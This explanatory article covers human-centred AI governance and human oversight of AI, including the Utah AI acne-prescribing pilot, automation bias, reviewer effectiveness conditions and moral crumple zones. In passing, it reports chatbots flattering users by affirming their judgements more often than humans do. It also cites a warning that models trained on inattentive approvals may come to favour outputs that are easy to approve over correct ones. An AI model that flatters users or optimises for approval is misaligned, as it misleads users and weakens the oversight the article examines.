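# Human-centred AI governance and the human in the loop: the case, the evidence and the problem of over-trust

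## What keeping a human in the loop means

Human-centred AI governance is an approach to controlling artificial intelligence (AI) that starts from the people who use a system and those its outputs affect. Its supporters want lawyers, ethicists and designers to shape a system alongside the engineers. They nearly always want a person to hold some power over what the system decides, too. Hospitals ask radiologists to check what an AI finds in a scan, and software companies ask programmers to approve the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run. Some laws now require such checks. The checks may fail, however, because people often trust machines too much and sometimes overrule them for bad reasons.

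The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a term from control engineering. It refers to a cycle in which a device measures something, acts on it and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A person is in the loop if the cycle cannot finish without them.

Writers use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to any system that people help operate by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. That definition covers both a doctor who must sign each prescription and a contractor who labels photographs for a training set. Narrower terms, based on when the person acts, are more useful for judging whether review protects anyone. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a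 person watches and can step in. With a human over the loop, a person sets the aims and limits and reviews results in aggregate. Moving from "in" to "on" to "over" lets one person cover more decisions but makes that person less able to stop any particular bad one.

### One pilot, three arrangements

A pilot in Utah is due to pass through all three. On 5 October 2026 a start-up called Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions issued by an AI. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one product if the licensing authority agrees. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult patient verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app generates a treatment plan and, if appropriate,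 a prescription.

The app can choose only among treatments that people approved beforehand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and excludes all oral drugs. Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block patients or send them to a clinician if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Within these limits, the physicians' role shrinks as the pilot goes on, over three stages of physician review that Bruce (2026) described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

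For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. This is a fairly strong form of keeping a human in the loop, since a faulty prescription reaches a patient only if both physicians approve it. Its strength depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each physician misses one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the same plausible-looking recommendations mislead them both, the second review will catch very few faults that the first missed.

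In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. The physician is a human on the loop, but a slow one. In the strict sense, a human on the loop could halt an action while it was under way, whereas this physician can only change a treatment that the patient may already have used for several days. The delay probably matters little for an acne cream, but a weekly check would come too late to count as intervention if a drug could do harm at the first dose.

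In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The human is now over the loop, because people have set the drug list and the hard stops in advance and mainly monitor the system's overall performance. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a system errs, but a poor way to catch a given error. If the app issues five faulty prescriptions in a month and no patient complains, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 59%.

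Published accounts differ on the review timetable. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The state office and the company both describe weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample, and their version is preferable because they negotiated the terms.

Nolla must meet several conditions before it can loosen the review. ABC News reported the company's account of them: at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second, 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. After a critical failure or severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that such an event also pauses the autonomous pathway and returns every prescription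 to a physician.

The agreement figure deserves some suspicion because it measures how often physicians accepted the AI's choice, not how often the choice was right. A physician who approves without looking hard produces high agreement, which then becomes a reason for less review. As a partial answer, state officials say in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* that they expect companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. That comparison is informative if the physicians form their own view of the patient first. If they see the AI's answer first, a low rate of disagreement could mean either that the AI is good or that the physicians have stopped questioning it.

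Some critics object to the staged design itself. In May, before the acne pilot began, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen sent its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which cited medical scholars' concern about pilots that start with physician review and then move towards independent AI action. The group wrote that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, but whether it is a fault depends on how much harm an unreviewed mistake can do, and acne creams are among the mildest cases.

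Responsibility remains even when human review is reduced. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, including those in the last stage that no physician has read. The contract, listed as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the activities it covers. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) make the general point in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that human oversight is a control and does not transfer accountability. They compare a reviewer who approves out of automation bias to a crumple zone, the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

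### The basic terms

Human oversight is the wider legal and organisational term for people monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system. In Utah, it includes the physicians' work as well as the monthly reports Nolla must file and the state's power to end the pilot, even though no official reads individual prescriptions.

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI output and can accept or override it, like each of the two physicians in the first stage. Overriding means replacing the AI's output with one's own decision. For example, a physician may see that the app has chosen tretinoin for a patient with easily irritated skin and prescribe something gentler.

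Reviewers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output without enough independent checking. For example, a physician who has approved sixty sensible prescriptions in a row might approve the next without opening the photographs. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A physician might see the app make one bad mistake and then rewrite most of its recommendations, although the app has a better record than the physician does.

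An observer cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone whether a reviewer trusts a system too much or too little. A reviewer who accepts 98% of outputs may be careless, or the system may be right 98% of the time. If the reviewer overrides a third of them, the cause may be stubbornness or a system that makes many mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs to know the right answer in each case. In acne treatment, where two competent physicians can choose differently, there may be no single right answer.

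### From cockpits and control rooms to AI policy

People supervised machines long before AI. Autopilots took over the steady work of flying and left the crew to watch the instruments. In chemical plants and power stations, automatic controllers held temperatures and pressures near their targets while operators waited for alarms in a control room. Engineers kept people in these jobs largely because nobody could predict every way an aircraft or a plant might fail.

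In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper on industrial processes that researchers on AI oversight still cite. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, which are mostly routine, and leave operators to handle faults, odd combinations of events and emergencies. Dealing with an emergency takes practised skill and an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing, and operators used to get both from the routine work. Automation therefore leaves them less prepared for the hardest part of their job.

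Someone who runs a boiler by hand adjusts it dozens of times in a shift and learns how quickly the pressure responds and what the boiler sounds like when something is wrong. If a controller takes over the adjusting, the same person may touch the valves twice a year, both times because the controller has failed. A more reliable controller makes this worse in one respect, because the operator goes longer without practice between failures. As Mitchell and colleagues restate the irony, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decline, until the operator is least ready when intervention matters most.

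Telling operators to pay closer attention does not answer Bainbridge. Attention does not replace practice, and the operator in her account lacks practice because the system is working as its designers intended. Her argument does leave the size of the effect open. Skill might fade in weeks or hold for years, and employers can schedule practice if they are willing to pay for it. (Measurements of deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving its practice to a machine, exist for some kinds of work.)

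The Utah pilot has the same division of labour, which its backers present as a benefit. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that dermatologists busy with basic acne could focus on melanoma instead. This may be a clear gain for experienced dermatologists, and presumably for patients who now wait months. Bainbridge's worry applies more to trainees, who learn what ordinary skin disease looks like by seeing many cases.

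Data protection law took up human involvement for a different reason, which was to keep people from losing a job, a loan or a benefit to a computer with nobody to appeal to. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in 2018, kept that protection and added a right to obtain human intervention in some of the excepted cases. The person's role in these laws is to hear objections, which someone can do well without being better than the machine at predicting who will repay a loan.

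Mitchell and colleagues trace today's human in the loop to three traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. Policymakers have since written human oversight into AI law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats it as a main safeguard for high-risk systems and names automation bias as a risk.

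All three roles can now fall on one user. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little direction. Someone using an agent to write software may have to judge whether each proposed action is safe and give permission for it, while trying to get their own work done. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also warn that if developers treat these inattentive approvals as a sign of success, later training can favour outputs that are easy to approve over outputs that are correct.

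Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that an agent demands more of its user, who must authorise its actions as they unfold rather than judge a set of returned results. They are probably right that this is more work, but people may still adapt, and only observing them doing the work can settle whether they will.

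### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theories like Bainbridge's identify a mechanism and predict where problems will appear, but they don't estimate how large those problems will be. Policy documents show what reviewers must do and who is responsible for a failure, but they are weak evidence of what reviewers actually do. For example, Utah's rules require two physicians to approve each early prescription, and a physician can comply whether the review takes five seconds or five minutes.

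Controlled experiments come closest to isolating causes. A researcher can plant errors in an AI's advice, vary whether people see that advice before or after they form their own view, and count the errors they fail to catch. Because the researcher knows the right answers, they can distinguish over-trust from justified trust. But many experiments are less realistic than actual work, because the tasks are short and participants will not face a patient or a judge if they get one wrong.

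Records of systems in use reflect real working conditions. They can show how often professionals override a system and sometimes what happened next, but the correct decision often remains unknown, and detecting rare harms takes many cases. If none of Utah's first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 3%. Interviews and observation at work can reveal why reviewers behave as they do, including pressures of time and pay that logs don't record, but these studies usually cover small groups and rely partly on what people say about themselves. Trials of remedies compare review with and without a change, such as requiring physicians to write down their own choice before they see the AI's. They can show whether the change reduces errors and how much extra time it takes the reviewer.

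## The case for combining technical, legal, ethical and design expertise

The argument for governing AI with several kinds of expertise is that harm can come from a system's model, the people who use it, the organisation around them, the law that applies to it, or some combination of these. Each discipline trains its members to examine only some of these sources, so if one discipline governs a system alone, faults in the sources it does not examine will usually remain.

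The claim about where harms arise has decent support. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, cite research by Zając and colleagues on machine-learning systems in clinics, where most problems at deployment came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and routines. Testing the model alone would have missed them. The claim about disciplines is harder to test, and some engineers do think about law. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people look hardest where their training and job direct them.

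Advocates differ on which disciplines to include. *Employ a socio-technical approach to human-centred AI*, a guideline from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists human factors, psychology, organisational behaviour and human-AI interaction. Others add law and philosophy.

Even if all of this is right, bringing the disciplines together may not close the gaps. The specialists must also understand one another, share what they find, and have enough power to change the system. Much of the dispute about multidisciplinary governance concerns these conditions.

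### What human-centred design adds

Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, abilities and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them. Designers watch people do the work, build a rough version, let some of those people try it, and revise it to fix what goes wrong. Watching people use the system can show how a tired reviewer responds to its output. Model testing, which compares outputs with known answers, and rules, which set out what a company must do, don't include this observation.

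In *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues explain that engineers can measure a machine's storage or response time in a laboratory, but can't establish whether people can control a system without studying its users, because control depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and where. For example, Shapley values estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. A designer can draw the same values in several ways, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. One chart might help a reviewer notice that a postcode is leading to loan refusals, while another might only persuade the reviewer that the system is fair.

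Calero Valdez and colleagues offer cookie banners as a warning. The General Data Protection Regulation aimed to give people control over their data, but its most visible result was a flood of consent forms, some with misleading designs. The example is a little unfair, since an older EU directive already required consent for most cookies. Still, a duty to ask for consent does little if people click whatever closes the box, and a duty to explain an AI's output could prove just as ineffective.

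Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development*, had made a similar case about the draft AI Act. They pointed out that its duties on testing, risk management and human oversight are design requirements, and that human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, could help meet them. Researchers from that field wrote much of both papers, so they are partly arguing for their own importance. But Calero Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that sound theories of human-AI interaction are still in development, and they leave open whether the field can show that a particular interface gives people the control the Act demands.

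### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to ask what someone needs to reduce the risks of an AI system. They propose four conditions, each of which is necessary and which together are enough to make a person effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

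Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. Engineers build the control, and managers and lawyers decide who has authority to use it. Reviewers lack causal power if they have no control, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an office where nobody acts on their objections.

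Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. Some of that knowledge is expertise in the task, as when a physician who knows a disease well notices a wrong diagnosis. Interface designers and specialists in explaining AI outputs can add to that knowledge. Anchoring can undermine epistemic access, since a judge who sees a "high risk" score may then notice mainly the facts that fit it. Automation bias can also undermine it, especially when a system rarely errs.

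Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. It depends on working conditions at least as much as on character. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Exhaustion has a similar effect. Work psychologists can help by designing jobs with more variety, useful feedback and a manageable workload.

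A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Ethicists can help define what reviewers should aim for, and managers decide what reviewers are rewarded for. The worst failure is malice, as when a racist reviewer of university admissions overrides high rankings for people of colour. A European Commission experiment on hiring and lending examined biased overriding. Intentions can also fail because duties conflict. For example, a personnel manager who must correct unfairness may also have to invite only the candidates who look best on paper. Making reviewers accountable can help, but if they must file a report each time they override the system, some will let errors stand.

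A reviewer needs all four conditions, so spending money on one may achieve little while another is missing. Suppose each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the system errs, independently of the others. All four then hold in about 66% of those cases. Perfect explanations, which raise epistemic access to 100%, would increase that to 73%. But if reviewers have fitting intentions in only 30% of those cases, the same explanations would increase it from 22% to 24%. In practice, the conditions are not independent, since exhaustion damages several at once, but the example shows why a company cannot make up for a badly designed job with a better dashboard.

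A weakness of the account is that "sufficient" power and knowledge seem to mean enough to avert the risk. This makes it close to true by definition that someone who meets all the conditions will be effective, so no experiment could refute it. The conditions work better as a checklist. Sterz and colleagues used them this way on the EU AI Act and found little in its text that corresponds to fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same checklist to user interfaces. Sterz and colleagues concede that the conditions are vague, but defend this by saying that different settings need different levels of power and knowledge. They also say that applying the conditions to complex cases takes multidisciplinary teams, and that some of the links between particular measures and conditions need considerable empirical research.

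Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers from AI, psychology, philosophy, law and human-computer interaction adopted the framework's four conditions. Six of the seven people who had proposed the conditions took part, so this endorsement is only partly independent. The seminar also added a reason to include ethicists, as its legal working group concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much oversight is enough and that any threshold requires a value judgement.

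### The people around the reviewer

The four conditions describe an individual, but that person's knowledge and power depend partly on other people. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on the relationships professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, expertise is partly social. A radiologist learns to recognise a doubtful result by discussing hard cases with colleagues, and may do so less often once a system displays a confident answer.

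Banks supports this with a study in which leading chatbots affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the flattering models. The study is good evidence that chatbots flatter people, but only indirect evidence that doctors or judges will consult each other less. Testing that would require studying them at work. Banks's argument about developers is stronger. Professionals can help developers choose and repair data and monitor models, while a user acting alone can do little about bias that entered the system earlier.

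*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient provides real-time oversight. A designer who monitors many scans for declining accuracy, and retrains the model if necessary, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand retraining provides compliance oversight. The same person may work in more than one layer, but each layer requires different information.

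In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published 15 recommendations for human-centred AI, which Research Features describes in a profile of his work. He wants engineering teams to keep audit trails, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and to test their data for bias. He wants managers to build a safety culture in which staff report failures and near misses, and regulators, auditors, insurers and professional bodies to provide independent oversight from outside the company. Several of the proposals borrow from aviation, which is a reason to take them seriously but doesn't prove that they work for AI. According to the profile, each recommendation still needs research and testing. Shneiderman expects that his changes "will take decades to be widely adopted", but developers replace their models every few months.

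Sigfrids and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, find three faults in how policy papers use "human-centred". Policymakers borrowed the idea from product design, where the human is a user, without adapting it to government. They tie it mainly to human rights, which protect a minimum and leave out much of human well-being. They also define it so loosely that officials cannot tell what to do. Sigfrids and colleagues would add the perspectives of communities and society to that of the user. A navigation app, for example, can suit every driver who uses it and still send heavy traffic down a residential street. Tests with users would not reveal this problem because the residents are not users.

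### One hiring tool, five examiners

Suppose a retailer uses a tool that scores job applications, and recruiters interview the highest scorers. Over a year, 10,000 people apply and 500 get interviews. The tool has one serious fault. It marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history.

An engineer tests whether the tool's scores predict the ratings that managers later give new staff. They do, and including gaps in employment makes the predictions slightly better, so the tool passes. But the engineer has assumed that the managers' ratings are accurate, and would miss the possibility that some managers underrate people who have taken time out of work.

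A lawyer sees that the penalty for career breaks might amount to indirect sex discrimination, because women take more of these breaks to care for children. To establish that, the lawyer needs someone else to calculate interview rates for men and women. The lawyer also confirms that a named recruiter has authority to override any score, but can't tell from the paperwork whether the recruiter ever does.

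An ethicist asks whether the retailer should penalise people for looking after a child or a sick parent, even if the penalty is lawful and the prediction accurate, and recommends that the tool ignore employment gaps. But without technical help, the ethicist may not realise that deleting the "gap" field changes little if the model can still infer gaps from employment dates.

An interface designer spends a day watching recruiters work through a ranked list of applicants. The recruiters start at the top and stop when they have filled the interview slots. Since they never open a low-scoring application, their authority to override the scores doesn't help applicants at the bottom. The designer can add a random sample of low scorers to each recruiter's list. But a designer who doesn't question the scores might produce a clear and pleasant screen for an unfair model.

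Only the rejected applicant knows that she spent the gap in her work history running a relative's shop, because the form had no place to say so. But she can't see the pattern across applicants, and because the tool rejects 95% of them, her own rejection looks ordinary. If 1,000 applicants had gaps and only ten of them got interviews, their success rate was 1%, against about 5.4% for everyone else. Only someone with all the records could discover that. Langer and colleagues report that the group discussing job-matching platforms at the Dagstuhl seminar also distinguished risks to individuals from risks that appear only in aggregate.

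One experienced person might notice all of this, but a company can't count on employing someone like that. To repair the tool, the retailer needs the missing fact from the applicant, the engineer's figures, a legal and ethical judgement about the penalty, and a screen that prompts recruiters to look at the people the penalty affected.

### Whether mixed teams and participation improve outcomes

There is little direct evidence that mixed teams do better. A good test would assign similar systems to mixed teams and to engineers working alone, then count the harms after release, but this literature contains no such trial. *AI LEGO* (2025), which covers a similar subject, studied 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and an interface designer. Because every team was mixed, the study cannot show that mixed teams do better than others.

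There are a few more results on participation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) tested a system built from many participants' models. Thirty annotators each compared 75 pairs of responses without knowing which system had produced them, and overall they clearly preferred the participatory system. The comparison was careful, but it measured which answers people liked, not whether participation makes a system safer or fairer. The gain may also have come from combining several models rather than from involving more people.

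*The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine participatory projects and reports disagreement over whether such projects shift power or merely uphold existing plans. In one of the nine, an algorithm produced more equitable outcomes on historical data than human-led methods had. This result is encouraging, but a test on past data reveals little about how people would use the algorithm, and it does not separate the effect of participation from that of automation. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can improve task performance and uncover risks that developers miss, but it also describes most participatory efforts as limited in scope.

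The narrower claim that different people find different problems has better support. Langer and colleagues summarise work by Motahhare Eslami on how users who investigate algorithms themselves often find harms that formal audits miss. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that detailed answers required people with expertise in the task, the technology, and AI governance and ethics. In each case, using the template revealed risks that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. However, they were testing their own template and did not measure whether it reduced harm.

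Finding a problem helps only if someone acts on it, and public consultation has a mixed record of leading to action. Sigfrids and colleagues describe vTaiwan, an online process through which citizens and officials in Taiwan work out digital legislation. By 2018 it had taken up 26 national issues, and more than 80% had led to decisive government action. By contrast, Iceland's crowdsourced draft constitution of 2011 never became law. Sigfrids and colleagues attribute Taiwan's success to closer ties between the consultation and the institutions that make decisions. That seems plausible, although the 80% figure measures the consultation's influence rather than the quality of the resulting rules.

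### Objections and replies

Some critics see "human-centred" as a slogan that lets companies appear ethical without changing anything. Sigfrids and colleagues, who favour the approach, share this worry and call the practice ethics washing. The best reply is to replace the slogan with questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether reviewers can stop the system, whether they have time to read the file, and what happens to them if they override the system. A company can still answer dishonestly, but an auditor can then show that the answer is false.

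Token participation is a more damaging problem because there is evidence of it. Kallina and colleagues analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI, surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who were not users, but only 11% had involved them. Companies mostly brought outsiders in to test prototypes or usability, after they had made the main decisions. None of the interviewees had set a system's objectives with the people it would affect. The percentages are rough, since most respondents came from an online research panel, but the gaps are large.

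Defenders can fairly answer that this shows how seldom companies try real participation, and leaves open how well it works when they do. But they then need to explain why companies would change. Eight of the ten interviewees told Kallina and colleagues that the results of involving outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. Outside assessment might help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scale on which a team scores lowest if it has engaged none of the relevant groups, and highest if it has engaged representatives of all of them and given them easy ways to comment, though a team could probably get the top score while ignoring most of what it heard.

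Mixed teams also cost money and take time, partly because their members have to learn to understand one another. Sigfrids and colleagues cite research on central government in which the parties lacked a shared language and talked more about technology, costs and efficiency than about ethics. *Which Humans?* (2025) adds that wanting to scale a product may conflict with solutions built around a particular community. These costs are a good reason to match the effort to the possible harm. A tool that helps decide where a child will live probably needs an ethicist, but a spelling checker doesn't. Early involvement can also save money. *Which Humans?* recommends starting from the problem without assuming that AI is the answer, and a team that does so may find it doesn't need to build the system.

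Finally, when many people share oversight, each may assume that somebody else has caught the fault. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that even with only two formally designated overseers, neither would take responsibility. The usual remedy is to write the duties down. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* checks each group's involvement against a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, and whom the team must consult or inform. The retailer in the hiring example would be wise to consult five kinds of specialist and also give one named person the authority to halt the tool.

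## The arguments for a human reviewer, and when one improves accuracy

An organisation may appoint a human reviewer to catch the AI's errors, use judgement in unusual cases, answer for the decisions, or hear complaints from the people affected. Defenders of human review often cite all four jobs together, which can hide that a particular reviewer is bad at some of them. A reviewer who makes a system less accurate has failed at catching errors, but may still be worth employing to hear complaints.

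### Four jobs for a reviewer

Most people expect a human reviewer to catch errors, and how well this works depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary hospital where doctors check diagnoses made by a tool called DocBot. Suppose DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors, working alone, manage 80%. The doctors can still help if they can tell which of DocBot's diagnoses are wrong. But if they overrule DocBot every time they disagree with it, the hospital's accuracy will fall to 80%.

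The argument from judgement rests on the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own circumstances, without generalisations from others who resemble them. Binns (2019) calls this individual justice in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. A model can't provide it because it gives the same output to everyone with the same values for the features it uses. Adding features makes the groups of matching people smaller, but the model still treats each person according to what happened to earlier members of the group. A reviewer can consider a fact that the model has no field for, such as the rejected job applicant's years of running a relative's shop. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

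If that is right, the argument holds even where the model is more accurate than the reviewer on average. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera applies similar reasoning to criminal courts, arguing that punishing people on the basis of predictions would infringe their right to be treated as individuals, however accurate the predictions were. The reviewer still needs time to read the file and the power to act on it. Binns also notes that judging each case on its merits can conflict with treating similar people alike, and that some people may get more of the reviewer's judgement than others. For example, a recruiter who closely reads only the well-written letters gives individual justice only to applicants who write well.

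In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) replies that people generalise too, and that machines can also use evidence about the individual. Governments already rely on population statistics when they require seat belts, so he sees no obvious objection to using them for other predictions. He is more cautious about blame for past acts. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably guess that it was blue at noon, but a friend who looked at it then has better grounds, because the friend would have noticed a different colour. Individual justice therefore seems a stronger reason for human judgement when an official decides whether someone did wrong than when a lender estimates whether someone will repay.

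The argument from answerability is that nobody can discipline software, whereas a person can explain a decision, apologise for it and lose a job over it. To be answerable, the person needs some control over what happened but doesn't need to be more accurate than the AI. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and tracing means that someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who chose the tool, knew its error rate and could have withdrawn it meets the tracing condition much better than a clerk who clicks "approve".

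A human reviewer's last job is to hear appeals. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. They model this right on due process, the American legal guarantee of fair procedure.

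An official who hears an appeal has an advantage over a routine reviewer, because the person appealing may supply information that the AI never had. The official can therefore correct the AI even if they predict less accurately than it does. They need the authority to change the result and the ability to tell a good objection from a bad one, so the argument for having a person hear appeals depends partly on that person's accuracy.

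People seem to want a human involved in decisions. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked participants about hypothetical cases in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions with high human involvement as the fairest and fully automated ones as the least fair. This is good evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't show that human involvement achieves anything. In-Mind warns that patients may trust DocBot more because they assume a doctor can explain or change DocBot's diagnosis, when the doctor can do neither.

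### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq concludes that none of these arguments could justify a general legal right to a human decision, like the one in European data protection law. He argues that where a person and a machine can both do a task, the machine will often make fewer mistakes, and that a person who checks its output may miss its errors and add new ones. He cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

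He also cites the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that judges apply without a computer. From 2005, the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the guidelines, and differences between judges' sentences then almost doubled in some places. The probation studies are better evidence for his claim, because differences between judges show that sentencing became less consistent, but consistent sentences can also be wrong.

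Huq objects to appeals for a different reason. He doubts that the people who appeal will mostly be those whose cases the machine decided wrongly. He thinks wealth, education and social class are more likely to determine who complains. He contrasts Catherine Taylor with an imaginary "Elizabeth Taylor", whom the machine correctly refused but who appeals anyway. An official can't easily tell the two apart. Granting Elizabeth's claim may take money from someone who needs it, and releasing the wrong defendant on bail may lead to a violent crime. If the system lacks important information, Huq would also rather add it for everybody than correct one file at a time.

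He also questions whether human decisions respect people's dignity. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to explain their failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike them. The claimant may prefer an impersonal machine. He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that has sound training data and meets common industry standards for performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions by humans or machines.

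Huq makes a strong case against human review as a way to raise accuracy, but a weaker one against appeals. He points out that criminal courts knowingly accept some wrongful convictions, so a single error by a machine doesn't prove that the machine wronged anyone. But criminal courts also let people appeal. Huq would rely on audits of the whole system, though he briefly concedes that complaints are one way for auditors to learn where to look. He limits his argument to tasks where enough data exist to predict something measurable, and would not let machines settle ethical questions.

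Other legal scholars draw different conclusions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the existing right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He wants the law to support human agency in other ways too, not only through humans in the loop.

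### Blame without control

The argument from answerability can also go wrong, because an organisation may put a person in the loop mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

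One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and left the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, although a pilot must lower it to recover from a stall. The angle at which the wings met the oncoming air eventually became so extreme that the computer classified the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

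American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less space to Airbus, which knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certified autopilots. An autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover failed, only the pilot was left to blame.

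In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and years later, in 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The operators in these cases did make mistakes, as Elish accepts. Her examples show that blame can exceed control, but she chose a few famous accidents, so they can't show how often it happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Elish suggests that crumple zones are more likely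 just after a highly publicised accident, and if the operator could see that something was wrong.

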